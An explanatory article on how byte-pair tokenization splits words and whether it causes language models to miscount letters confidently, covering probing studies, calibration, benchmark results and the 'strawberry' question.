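# Tokenization as a source of confident factual errors in language models

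## How a tokenizer cuts text and what counts as a confident error

Tokenization turns text into numbers that a language model can process. A language model is a program that computes, from the text so far, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by adding one piece after another. These pieces are called tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word, a group of digits or a single byte that the model handles as one unit. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model reads it and joins tokens back into text afterwards. The model can read and write only the tokens in a fixed list, its vocabulary. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries.

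Token-sensitive questions depend on the characters or digits inside tokens, such as how often a letter occurs in a word, what two long numbers add up to, or how to spell an unusual surname. The best known is how many r's are in "strawberry". Barolo writes that, until recently, models confidently got it wrong. The most advanced models now answer it correctly, but examples in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) show ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still failing on slight variants in November 2025. Barolo blames tokenization for the error. Xu and Ma (2024) tested that explanation in *LLM The Genius Paradox* and rejected it. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a tokenizer splits words.

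### Byte-pair encoding

Most large models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression algorithm. A developer runs it once, on a large sample of text, before training the model. The algorithm starts from single characters or bytes, counts how often each pair of neighbors occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. Each round adds one token to the vocabulary, and the developer stops at a size that suits the model. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) demonstrates this on the string aaabdaaabac, which three merges shorten from eleven symbols to five.

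A toy sample of real words shows more clearly what happens to spelling. Suppose it contains "stay" five times, "saw" four times, "raw" four times, "straw" three times and "say" once. That makes 62 letters, and the starting vocabulary is the six different letters: a, r, s, t, w and y. The most frequent pair is a-w, which occurs in "saw", "raw" and "straw" for a total of 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 times, followed by s-t with 8. The first merge therefore creates the token "aw", which is treated as a single symbol in later counts.

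| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + w | 11 | s-t-a-y, s-aw, r-aw, s-t-r-aw, s-a-y |
| 2 | s + t | 8 | st-a-y, s-aw, r-aw, st-r-aw, s-a-y |
| 3 | r + aw | 7 | st-a-y, s-aw, raw, st-raw, s-a-y |
| 4 | a + y | 6 | st-ay, s-aw, raw, st-raw, s-ay |

The sample has shrunk from 62 symbols to 30, and the vocabulary has grown from six entries to ten. A fifth merge would make "stay" a single token. The tokenizer keeps the merges as an ordered list. To cut a new word, it splits the word into letters and applies the merges in that order.

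The word "stray" is not in the sample. The first and third merges do not apply to it, because it has no "aw". The second joins s and t, and the fourth joins a and y, so the result is st-r-ay. "Straw", which differs only in its last letter, becomes st-raw. The letter r is a token of its own in "stray" but part of a longer token in "straw", only because "raw" was common in the sample.

With b and e added to the starting letters, the same four merges would cut "strawberry" into st-raw-b-e-r-r-y. Real tokenizers usually avoid missing letters by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, with roughly one byte per English letter. As the online guide *Tokenization* points out, they can therefore encode any input, including emoji and other scripts.

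Because merges are based on frequency, the pieces need not mean anything. Haslett reports in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* that GPT-4 splits "encodings" into enc-odings and "misgovern" into mis-g-overn. In capitals, "ENCODINGS" becomes EN-COD-INGS. A larger vocabulary does not fix this, because it turns more words into single tokens. "Government", "governance" and "governor" are one token each in GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o, so none of them contains a separate "govern".

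A tokenizer splits text that was scarce in its training sample into smaller pieces. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) compares translations of one sentence. The English version takes 13 tokens in GPT-4 and the Russian version takes 28. In GPT-5's newer vocabulary, which has 200,019 entries compared with GPT-4's 100,277, the Russian version takes 14.

Developers accept these oddities because the simpler designs have worse drawbacks. A vocabulary of whole words is never complete, since new names and technical terms keep appearing. Older systems replaced any word outside the vocabulary with a single "unknown" token and, as Xu and Ma note, lost the information in it. A vocabulary of characters or bytes has no such gaps, but it splits text into several times as many tokens. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level tasks, English inputs averaged 3.17 characters per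 token across the public tokenizers. Random strings, which contain fewer frequent pairs to merge, averaged 1.89.

Longer token sequences take more computation because the model relates each token to the ones before it, and they use up more of the limited number of tokens it can take in at a time. Byte-level models, which read and write single bytes, avoid the problem of hidden letters. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news item from October of that year, describes a method for converting an existing subword model into a byte-level one with less than one percent of the usual training. It also reports that byte-level models are not yet a viable alternative in practice.

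### What the model receives

The model's input is a list of numbers, and every vocabulary entry has a fixed number. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows that the GPT-4 tokenizer turns "strawberry" into 496, 675 and 15717, which stand for "str", "aw" and "berry". The numbers are only labels, so token 497 need not resemble token 496.

The model uses each token's number to select one row of a table, which Karpathy and Turgutlu call the embedding table. The row is a list of hundreds or thousands of values, called the token's vector, and the model computes with these vectors. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a table with one row for each. Training adjusts the values until they help to predict text, so tokens that appear in similar contexts acquire similar vectors. The vector for "cat", for example, ends up nearer to the one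 for "dog" than to the one for "democracy".

This chain contains no letters, and neither the number 15717 nor the design of the table indicates that "berry" has five letters, two of them r's. The vectors follow spelling only loosely. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine similarity of 0.21 between "assignment" and its parts "assign" and "ment", on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 that they have no direction in common. For "import" and its parts "im" and "port", the figure is 0.13. Some of this distance is appropriate, since "import" has little to do with ports and the vectors reflect how people use words.

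A model can still learn spelling indirectly, because its training text includes words spelled out letter by letter, typing errors and capitalized forms, all of which provide evidence of how tokens are spelled. A commenter on *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares the model to a person who hears the word "strawberry" and can spell it even though the sound contains no letters. The post's author accepts the comparison but insists that the model is relying on memory, which fails for tokens that are seldom spelled out in the training text. A program working on characters would simply count the letters. How many spellings real models remember has to be tested.

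The model also produces its output as tokens. It assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. At the end, the tokenizer converts the token numbers back into characters. A model is therefore a probability distribution over strings of tokens, as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) stresses, while its users think in strings of characters.

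### Standard and alternative segmentations

A segmentation is one way of cutting a string into tokens. With the ten-entry vocabulary from the toy sample, "straw" has six segmentations. The beginning can be st or s-t, and the rest can be raw, r-aw or r-a-w. The tokenizer only ever produces st-raw, because it applies its merges in a fixed order and never skips one that fits. That is the standard segmentation, and the other five are alternative segmentations. Decoding simply joins the tokens, so all six produce "straw".

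A word's standard segmentation depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, which is why published accounts of "strawberry" contradict each other. GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, produces str-aw-berry. The blog post *strawberry tokenisation* originally gave straw-berry, an error corrected in December 2025. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives st-raw-berry as the typical split, which is what GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k_base, produces for the bare word. Another circulating version, str-raw-berry, cannot come from any tokenizer because it contains four r's and "strawberry" has three.

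How a word is split also depends on what comes before it. Most words in running text follow a space, and vocabularies commonly include that space in the token so it doesn't have to be encoded separately. The programmer Simon Willison points out that in GPT-2's vocabulary, "The" is token 464, while lowercase "the" with a leading space is token 262. With a leading space, "strawberry" is a single token for GPT-4o, number 101830. GPT-4o therefore receives the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" as eight tokens, one of which is the whole word, and neither of the well-known three-part splits occurs.

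| String | Tokenizer | Standard segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| strawberry, no space before it | GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | str-aw-berry |
| strawberry, no space before it | GPT-4o (o200k_base) | st-raw-berry |
| strawberry, after a space | GPT-4o (o200k_base) | one token |
| STRAWBERRY, after a space | GPT-4o (o200k_base) | four tokens |
| unbelievable, no space before it | GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | un-belie-vable |
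| unbelievable, after a space | GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | one token |
| unbelievable, no space before it | GPT-4o (o200k_base) | un-bel-ievable |

The last line comes from *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), and other words behave similarly. In *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022), "signature" is one token after a space but splits into sign-ature without one, and "signAture" after a space becomes sign-At-ure. Tokenizers from different companies can differ even more. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five.

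Anyone who suspects that tokenization caused an error should therefore run the model's tokenizer on the exact prompt, including its spaces, capitals and quotation marks, because the bare word may be split differently. This check is impossible for some commercial models because their companies have not published the tokenizers, so *SyntaxBench* leaves those models out of its token analysis.

Models read text in its standard segmentation but can generate it in others. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, bracketed words in news articles and asked openly available models to replace each one with a different word. In some of the more than 11,000 replacements, the output contained the original word in different tokens. For example, "unbelievable" can go in as the single token 66917 and come back as the sequence 602, 8145, 179086. They call these cases phantom edits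 and conclude that the models treated a new token sequence as a new word.

Another possible, more mundane explanation is that a model failed to find a replacement and copied the word in different pieces. The brackets may have encouraged this, since a word directly after a bracket has no space before it and so may begin with a different token. In either case, alternative segmentations appear in ordinary output. This matters for measurement because the probability of one token list is then only part of the probability of the text it spells.

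### Calibration and confidence

A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with a warning. Whether readers can trust a model's warnings depends on its calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the usual definition, in which a fraction p of the answers that a calibrated model gives with confidence p are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

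Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it differs from accuracy. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a correctness judgment and a confidence score for each answer. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. Their product, the sequence probability, is easy to interpret for a one-token answer but takes more care for longer ones. An evaluator can also ask the model for its confidence, in words or as a percentage, which is called stated confidence. The model's behavior can also indicate confidence, since it may hedge ("I think", "probably"), express doubt, or abstain by declining to answer or saying it does not know.

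These signals can disagree. A model may give the token "2" a probability of 0.55, with "3" almost as likely, and still state flatly that there are two r's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Token probabilities help developers who have access to them, but people in a chat window and most programs that take a model's output as input receive only the text.

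A confident error is a wrong answer given with high measured probability, with high stated confidence, or with no sign of doubt. These need to be distinguished because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* records a typical case. The researchers asked an ordinary model to count the r's in "strawberry" step by step. It spelled the word out correctly, letter by letter, then reported seeing one R and concluded that there were two. The model's behavior was confident because it expressed no doubt, but the exchange does not show what probability it gave to "2" or what percentage it would have stated. Tokenization alone may not explain the mistake, since the letters were already separate in the model's own output when it miscounted them. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* attributes the mistake to tokenization together with imperfect reasoning habits.

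Confident errors are worse than doubtful ones because the usual safeguards miss them. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong, and a reviewer checks every answer that shows doubt. If the first model shows doubt on 80 of its errors, the reviewer can catch those 80 but will miss the other 20. If the second shows doubt on none, the reviewer will miss all 100, although both models are 90% accurate. Readers also tend to act on wrong answers that sound sure and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. In automated systems, where one model's output feeds the next step, confidence often determines whether the system acts, asks a person or stops. An overconfident mistake at an early step carries into every later step. Hedging every answer does not help, because it does not show which answers are wrong.

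One confident error does not prove poor calibration. If a model is right on 95% of the answers to which it gives 95% confidence, it is well calibrated on those answers, even though five in every hundred are wrong. A model is poorly calibrated on a group of questions, such as those about letters or long numbers, when it makes many more errors on them than its confidence implies. A good average over all questions can hide this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

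## Testing what a model knows about the letters inside its tokens

A model that receives "berry" as a single number can still store the fact that the word contains two r's, just as it can store that Paris is in France. Such facts would be enough to count letters, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves. Every occurrence of a letter in a string falls inside exactly one token, so the count for the string is the sum of the counts for its tokens. For st-raw-berry, the sum is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. A table of these counts for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and an alphabet of 26 letters would not be very large, at 5.2 million small numbers.

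So a subword model can in principle count letters exactly. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces anything like that table and whether the model uses it to answer questions.

### What token vectors contain

Researchers use probes to look for spelling information stored in a model. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from the model's internal vectors while the model stays unchanged. If the probe succeeds on words it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain information about that property.

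In 2022, *What do tokens know about their characters* applied this method to the models of the time. For each letter of the alphabet, the researchers collected tokens, half of which contained the letter, and trained a probe to predict from a token's vector alone whether the letter was in it. They put all forms of the same word in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe could not succeed by recognizing near-duplicates.

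The probes reached an average F1 score of 93.7 out of 100 with vectors from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. F1 combines missed letters and false alarms into one figure. The probes scored 84.3 with GPT-2's vectors, at most 67.6 with GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and 48.4 with random vectors, close to the 50 or so expected from guessing. Rare letters such as q and z were the easiest to detect, and vowels were the hardest. The probes did no worse on rare tokens than on frequent ones, which is some evidence against the idea that models know only the spellings that people often write out.

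The same study traced some of this knowledge to grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a vector that marks a token as an adverb is also evidence that it contains a y. Such evidence is weak, however. Probes given only grammatical information reached 61.2 at best.

Varied segmentation is another likely source of this knowledge. GPT tokenizers keep "dictionary" whole after a space, split it into d-ictionary without one, and split the typo "dicionary" into d-icion-ary. The researchers estimated that a long word, with its inflected forms and misspellings, appears in over 200 different token sequences. A model that knows the letters can relate these sequences without learning each pair separately. To test the idea, the researchers trained simple word vectors on text after randomly changing how some words were split. Changing 5% of words raised the probe's score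 from 63.2 to 66.0, but changing 50% lowered it to 62.3. The gain is small, and these vectors are much simpler than a language model, so the mechanism is plausible but not established.

### Spelling a token out

Detecting a letter in a token is easier than spelling the token, which also requires knowing the order of the letters. "Stop" and "spot", for example, contain the same four letters. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested spelling on four open models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. They used tokens of at least five lowercase letters, gave each model a few worked examples, and accepted an answer only if every letter was right. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and accuracy fell with each later position.

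Probes were trained to name the letter at each position from the token's vector. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter in over 80% of cases but did steadily worse on later ones. The models still spelled those later letters correctly, so that information must have come from somewhere other than the token's vector.

The letter information emerges in the stack of layers through which a language model passes its vectors. Each layer revises every vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, a step called attention. When Hiraoka and Inui repeated the probing on the output of each layer, accuracy was moderate in the early layers, fell in the middle, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer. Above it, the probes could identify letters at all positions almost perfectly. In LLaMA3-8B, the breakthrough layer is about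 45% of the way up the stack. In three of the four models, it is also the layer where attention to the word being spelled is strongest.

Amber is the exception. Its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries, its token vectors reveal little even about the first letter, and its attention follows a different pattern.

To probe for the third letter of "token", Hiraoka and Inui used the model's state after it had already received "t o", which makes "k" easier to guess. Any model that spells well will also score highly in the last layers, because it is about to output the letter. The breakthrough therefore marks where the next letter becomes detectable, which need not be where the model stores the spelling.

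These results fit with those from 2022. Whether a token contains a y anywhere is a yes-or-no question, whereas naming its fourth letter means choosing among 26 and knowing the order. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that models learn spelling out as a separate task, and they don't expect success at it to carry over to spelling backwards or inserting letters.

### Counts that the model encodes but does not report

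Counting shows the gap between stored knowledge and answers most clearly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing among them would be right 33% of the time.

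The LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to almost everything, and LLaMA spread its answers nearly evenly regardless of the word. Versions with up to 9 billion parameters did no better. Most of the instruction-tuned versions instead alternated between "1" and "2" and were about 40% accurate.

Yet the correct count was often present inside the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes could read a letter's count from single tokens with over 90% accuracy in the early layers, and from the last token of the whole word with over 80%. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80%. The probes could recover the count even for words the model got wrong. None of the test words had appeared in the probes' training set.

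To find where the count loses out, Datta and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the unfinished vector after each layer and converts it into next-token probabilities as if it were the final one. They then tracked the gap between two of these probabilities:

gap = P(the answer the model finally gives) − P(the correct answer)

Suppose a model's default answer, "1", has a probability of 0.35 before the last layer and 0.60 after it, while the correct answer, "3", falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The last layer has widened the gap from 0.05 to 0.40. Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer raised the probability of the default answer by about 30%, compared with 7% in LLaMA3.2-3B.

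They checked the result with activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, for example one about the a's in "apple" and one about the a's in "ada", and copies the output of a single component from the first run into the second. If the answer moves toward the correct one for "apple", that component carries useful information. The measure is

restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

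where each term is the model's preference for the "apple" answer over its closest rivals: "clean" in the first run, "corrupted" in the second, and "patched" in the second run after the copying. A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means that the component works against the right answer. One attention component in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B scored about −0.10 to −0.15. No component specialized in carrying letter information to the answer.

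The evidence that these models encode the count is stronger than the evidence that they actively suppress it. The logit-lens figures come only from prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer necessarily ranks first in the final layer. The gap between the wrong and right answers also widens whenever a model settles on a wrong answer, even if nothing suppresses the right one. Patching provides separate evidence of suppression, but the clearest case is one component of one model. Datta and colleagues tested only single English words and models of up to 9 billion parameters.

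Other probing studies find that models hold more knowledge than is apparent from their answers. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) looked for knowledge of rhymes and syllables. It was usually easiest to detect in layers between 20% and 60% of the way through the model, and they warn that tests based on prompts may underestimate it.

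Default answers can make confidence measurements misleading. If a model outputs "1" by default and its last layer strengthens that tendency, a high probability for "1" doesn't show whether the model has counted.

### A test battery

Most evaluators can't look inside the model, so they have to ask questions to tell apart what it knows about a word's letters and how well it can use that knowledge. The six tasks below do this for the word "marmalade", progressing from spelling it to changing it.

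| Task | Item | Correct answer | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell | Spell "marmalade" with spaces between the letters. | m a r m a l a d e | The model does not know the spelling or cannot retrieve it. |
| Locate | What is the sixth letter of "marmalade"? | l | It can recite the letters in order but cannot pick one out. |
| Count | How many a's are in "marmalade"? | 3 | It does not add up what it knows, or it gives a default answer. |
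| Reverse | Write "marmalade" backwards. | edalamram | It cannot produce the letters outside their usual order. |
| Compare | Which has more m's, "marmalade" or "mammal"? | mammal | If it counts each word correctly on its own, it fails to combine the results. |
| Edit | Delete the second m from "marmalade". | maralade | It cannot find the letter, or it falls back on a familiar word. |

The spelling task comes first because a failure there makes the other five hard to interpret. Each item needs a fresh conversation so that letters written out for one task do not help with the next. Every item is also worth running twice, once asking for only the answer and once asking the model to write out the letters first. A model that passes only when it writes out the letters can produce the spelling but cannot use it in a single step. If it spells the word correctly but still fails both ways, the problem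 is in the counting or editing.

Reversal tests need care, because a model can fail them even when it has the word's spelling. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes models whose token vectors directly include spelling information. This improved letter counting by 14.8% and letter locating by 5.9%, but when asked to reverse a word, the models still wrote it forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw".

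A test needs many words for each task. For counting, the correct answers should be spread evenly over 0, 1, 2 and 3. If 70 of 100 test words contain the letter exactly once, a model that always outputs "1" scores 70% without counting. A table of the model's answers for each true count would show this. The words should also vary in their number of tokens and the letter's position, since Datta and colleagues found lower accuracy for words split into more tokens and for letters at the beginning or end.

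The evaluator should also record whether the model was in a reasoning mode, where it writes out its working at length before answering. *SyntaxBench* compared the same models with this mode on and off, and found that the mode can help, hurt or make no difference, depending on the model, the task and the number of examples in the prompt.

### Letters in practical tasks

Many ordinary tasks depend on the same abilities as counting the a's in "marmalade". *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tests nine models on ten such tasks, with 1,700 items in total. The tasks include masking digits in phone and card numbers, repairing text in which look-alike symbols have replaced letters, and reading maps drawn in characters. Hou and colleagues kept the logic simple so that errors would mostly reflect trouble with characters. They attribute the failures to tokenization. Xu and Ma dispute that explanation,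 and another benchmark, CharBench, is designed to test it.

The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, except in the last two rows. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 answer without a reasoning mode. The other models reason before answering, and o4-mini appears at both low and high reasoning settings.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
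| Turn text into a log of keystrokes | 90% | 99% | 86% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Rebuild text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 25% | 40% | 30% | 43% | 14% | 38% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 32% | 97% | 77% | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Repair text with look-alike symbols | 79% | 91% | 70% | 77% | 20% | 47% |
| Mask sensitive numbers | 59% | 98% | 54% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
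| Read the structure of a tree diagram | 43% | 96% | 78% | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| Read a map (Sokoban) | 48% | 98% | 79% | 99% | 74% | 89% |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 34% | 94% | 30% | 81% | 42% | 97% |
| Draw a table with aligned columns (alignment rate) | 21% | 36% | 41% | 24% | 34% | 59% |
| Find differences between two character grids (F1, maximum 1) | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

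Results on the two keystroke tasks support Hiraoka and Inui's warning. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 could split a text into single letters in most cases, but neither ever succeeded in reconstructing a text from a log of typed letters and backspaces.

Reasoning helps on most of these tasks. The o4-mini columns are the fairest evidence because they compare the same model at different reasoning settings, whereas GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much more than reasoning. The higher setting raised o4-mini's score from 42% to 97% on diagonal lines and from 0.58 to 0.95 on the character grids. Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a step they saw in the reasoning models' working, where the models split tokens into single characters before doing anything else.

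Reasoning models sometimes did worse. DeepSeek-R1 was worse at aligning tables than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4 repaired look-alike symbols far better than o4-mini did at either setting. Reasoning also uses many more tokens. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 2,102 tokens per item, compared with 21 for DeepSeek-V3.

Smaller models did badly with or without reasoning. None of the four Qwen-based models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters, rebuilt any text from its keystrokes. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did worse on most tasks than its ordinary counterpart. When Hou and colleagues forced it to reason for a fixed number of tokens on the biological sequences, its score peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then dropped. All of these scores date from January 2026 or earlier, and the leading companies have since released stronger models.

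### The "strawberry" question and its variants

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" became famous in the summer of 2024. According to *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* quotes the novelist John Scalzi, who said that after he got a model to accept the right number, it gave the wrong one again in the same conversation.

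In December 2025, Gülen reported in *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* that ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 answered "two", while Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Copilot and Perplexity answered "three". Gülen attributes the error to the word being split into st-raw-berry, where only two of the tokens contain an r. However, GPT-4o's tokenizer does not split the word that way after a space, and Gülen describes GPT-5.2's tokenizer as belonging to the same family as GPT-4o's. Gülen adds that earlier versions answered inconsistently and that GPT-5.2 answered "two" every time, but does not say how many times the question was asked.

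On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could now count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar confirmed this with GPT-5.5 (*ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass*, 2026), but when it asked about "cranberry", which also has three r's, the model answered two. Another user got the answer one. TechRadar suspects that OpenAI fixed specific cases by hand. Training on text that discusses the "strawberry" question could have the same effect without a deliberate fix.

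In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs reported that Google's AI Overview, the generated answer at the top of its search results, was finding P's in the word "Google". PC Gamer got the answer "2" in its own test, described in *There are two 'P's in the word Google*. It also asked how many r's are in "enigmatic" and got an answer that counted one but then spelled the word correctly, with no r. Google said it was working on a fix. In September, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) described a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the e's in a word and then defended its answer.

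Recent models usually get "strawberry" right, but some widely used products still fail on other words. Reports of these failures are single conversations that people shared because they went wrong, so they don't show how often the products fail. Search summaries and chatbots may run on fast models that do little reasoning, so their mistakes don't show what the strongest models can do.

A correct letter count for a famous word is weak evidence that a model counted, because it may have memorized the answer. The simplest check is to change how many times the letter appears. In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, users asked models about a misspelling with four r's. Several Gemini 2.0 models and GPT-4o answered three, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, listed the letters and answered four. A Gemini model with a reasoning mode also listed the letters, but it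 left out the extra r without mentioning it and answered three.

One user in the thread tried a whole series of spellings:

| String | Correct count | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| strawbery | 2 | 2 |
| strawberry | 3 | 3 |
| strawberrry | 4 | 3 |
| strawberrrry | 5 | 5 |

A model that repeated a memorized "three" would have missed three of the four. This one missed only "strawberrry", which its reply spelled "strawberry". It had apparently treated the extra "r" as a typo and answered about the correctly spelled word, which is often what a user wants.

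To separate the two explanations, a tester can state in the prompt that the string is spelled as intended and ask the model to copy it letter by letter before counting. If the copy is missing an r, the model has corrected the spelling. If the copy is right and the answer is still three, memorization or poor counting is more likely, and testing words that aren't well-known examples can help decide between them. A model that counts correctly in "strawberry" but not in "marmalade" and similar words has probably memorized the answer for "strawberry".

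Published variants also become less useful as tests over time. According to a later reply in the forum thread, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro included improvements that should fix the "strawberrry" error. An evaluator therefore needs new strings for each round of testing and should report results on famous words separately.

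## Deciding whether tokenization caused a letter error

A model may report two r's in "strawberry" because it has no access to the letters inside its tokens, because it has access to them but miscounts, or because it gives a default answer without counting. Only the first is a tokenization error in the strict sense, but all three produce the same wrong answer.

Researchers have used four experimental designs to distinguish these causes. They change how a word is segmented while keeping its text, correlate errors with token properties, compare strings that barely made it into the tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that barely missed it, or give the model a counting task in which tokenization doesn't obscure the items to be counted. These designs test different things, which accounts for much of the disagreement in the literature.

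### Changing the segmentation but not the text

If accuracy rises when each letter of a word becomes its own token, the standard segmentation contributed to the error. Two 2024 studies ran this test and reached opposite conclusions.

Xu and Ma asked nine models how often a given letter occurs in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o got 82.4% right, and the eight smaller open models got between 27.2% and 60.8%. In one test, Xu and Ma put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. In another, they overrode the tokenizer to split the word into single-letter tokens, leaving the rest of the question tokenized as usual. No separator helped every model, and single-letter tokens left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Xu and Ma therefore rejected tokenization as the cause.

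In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) found that tokenization had large effects on counting. They used random strings made from two letters, such as a and b, in four formats. In a plain string, the tokenizer merges neighboring letters into tokens of two to four letters. Spaces or commas keep the letters apart, but the separator often shares a token with the letter. Putting each letter in quotation marks, separated by commas, gives every letter its own token.

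The table shows how often GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly when it answered directly and when it was prompted to keep a running count.

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 20–30 letters, direct | 20–30 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
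| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 16.1% | 24.9% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 19.4% | 38.6% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 15.8% | 81.6% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the longest strings, giving every letter its own token barely helped when the model answered directly, and having it keep a running count on a plain string didn't help. Doing both raised accuracy from 6.4% to 56.1%. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with a running count. Its accuracy on the longest strings rose from 50.6% when they were plain to 87.3% with quotation marks and 91.4% with commas alone.

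This pattern explains a good part of the conflict. To count correctly, a model needs both the letters and a way to add them up, and fixing one does little while the other still fails. Xu and Ma changed the segmentation without asking for a running count. In that condition, Zhang and colleagues saw little improvement on longer strings. When Xu and Ma asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o came close to 100% accuracy on words in their standard segmentation.

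The test material also differed. A model may remember how the tokens of real words are spelled, but hardly any text spells out a token such as "abaa". Performance on random strings therefore depends far more on whether the model can see the letters.

Xu and Ma's words required very little counting. The target letter occurred at least once in every word and 1.22 times on average, so the correct answer must have been "1" for at least 78% of the words. (If the share were smaller, the average would be above 1.22, because every other word contained the letter at least twice.) A program that always output "1" would have beaten all the models except GPT-4o.

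Many of the open models' errors were on letters that occur only once, which require no adding up. Llama 3, for example, counted two a's in "confusable" but gave the right answer when it reasoned first. Separating the letters did not fix these errors, which suggests that the way the models tend to answer contributes to them. Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 55.4% depending on how the question was worded.

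### The cost of an unfamiliar segmentation

Alternative segmentations rarely appear in training, so they may hurt a model's performance enough to cancel out the benefit of visible letters. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on 20 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to spelling, by splitting the prompts either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its usual performance each model kept.

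| Instruction-tuned model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models performed better than one might expect on token sequences they had not trained on, but the drop in performance is large enough to hide a moderate benefit. A segmentation experiment that finds no improvement is therefore weak evidence that tokenization is harmless. An improvement is stronger evidence that tokenization contributed to the error, because it appears despite that drop.

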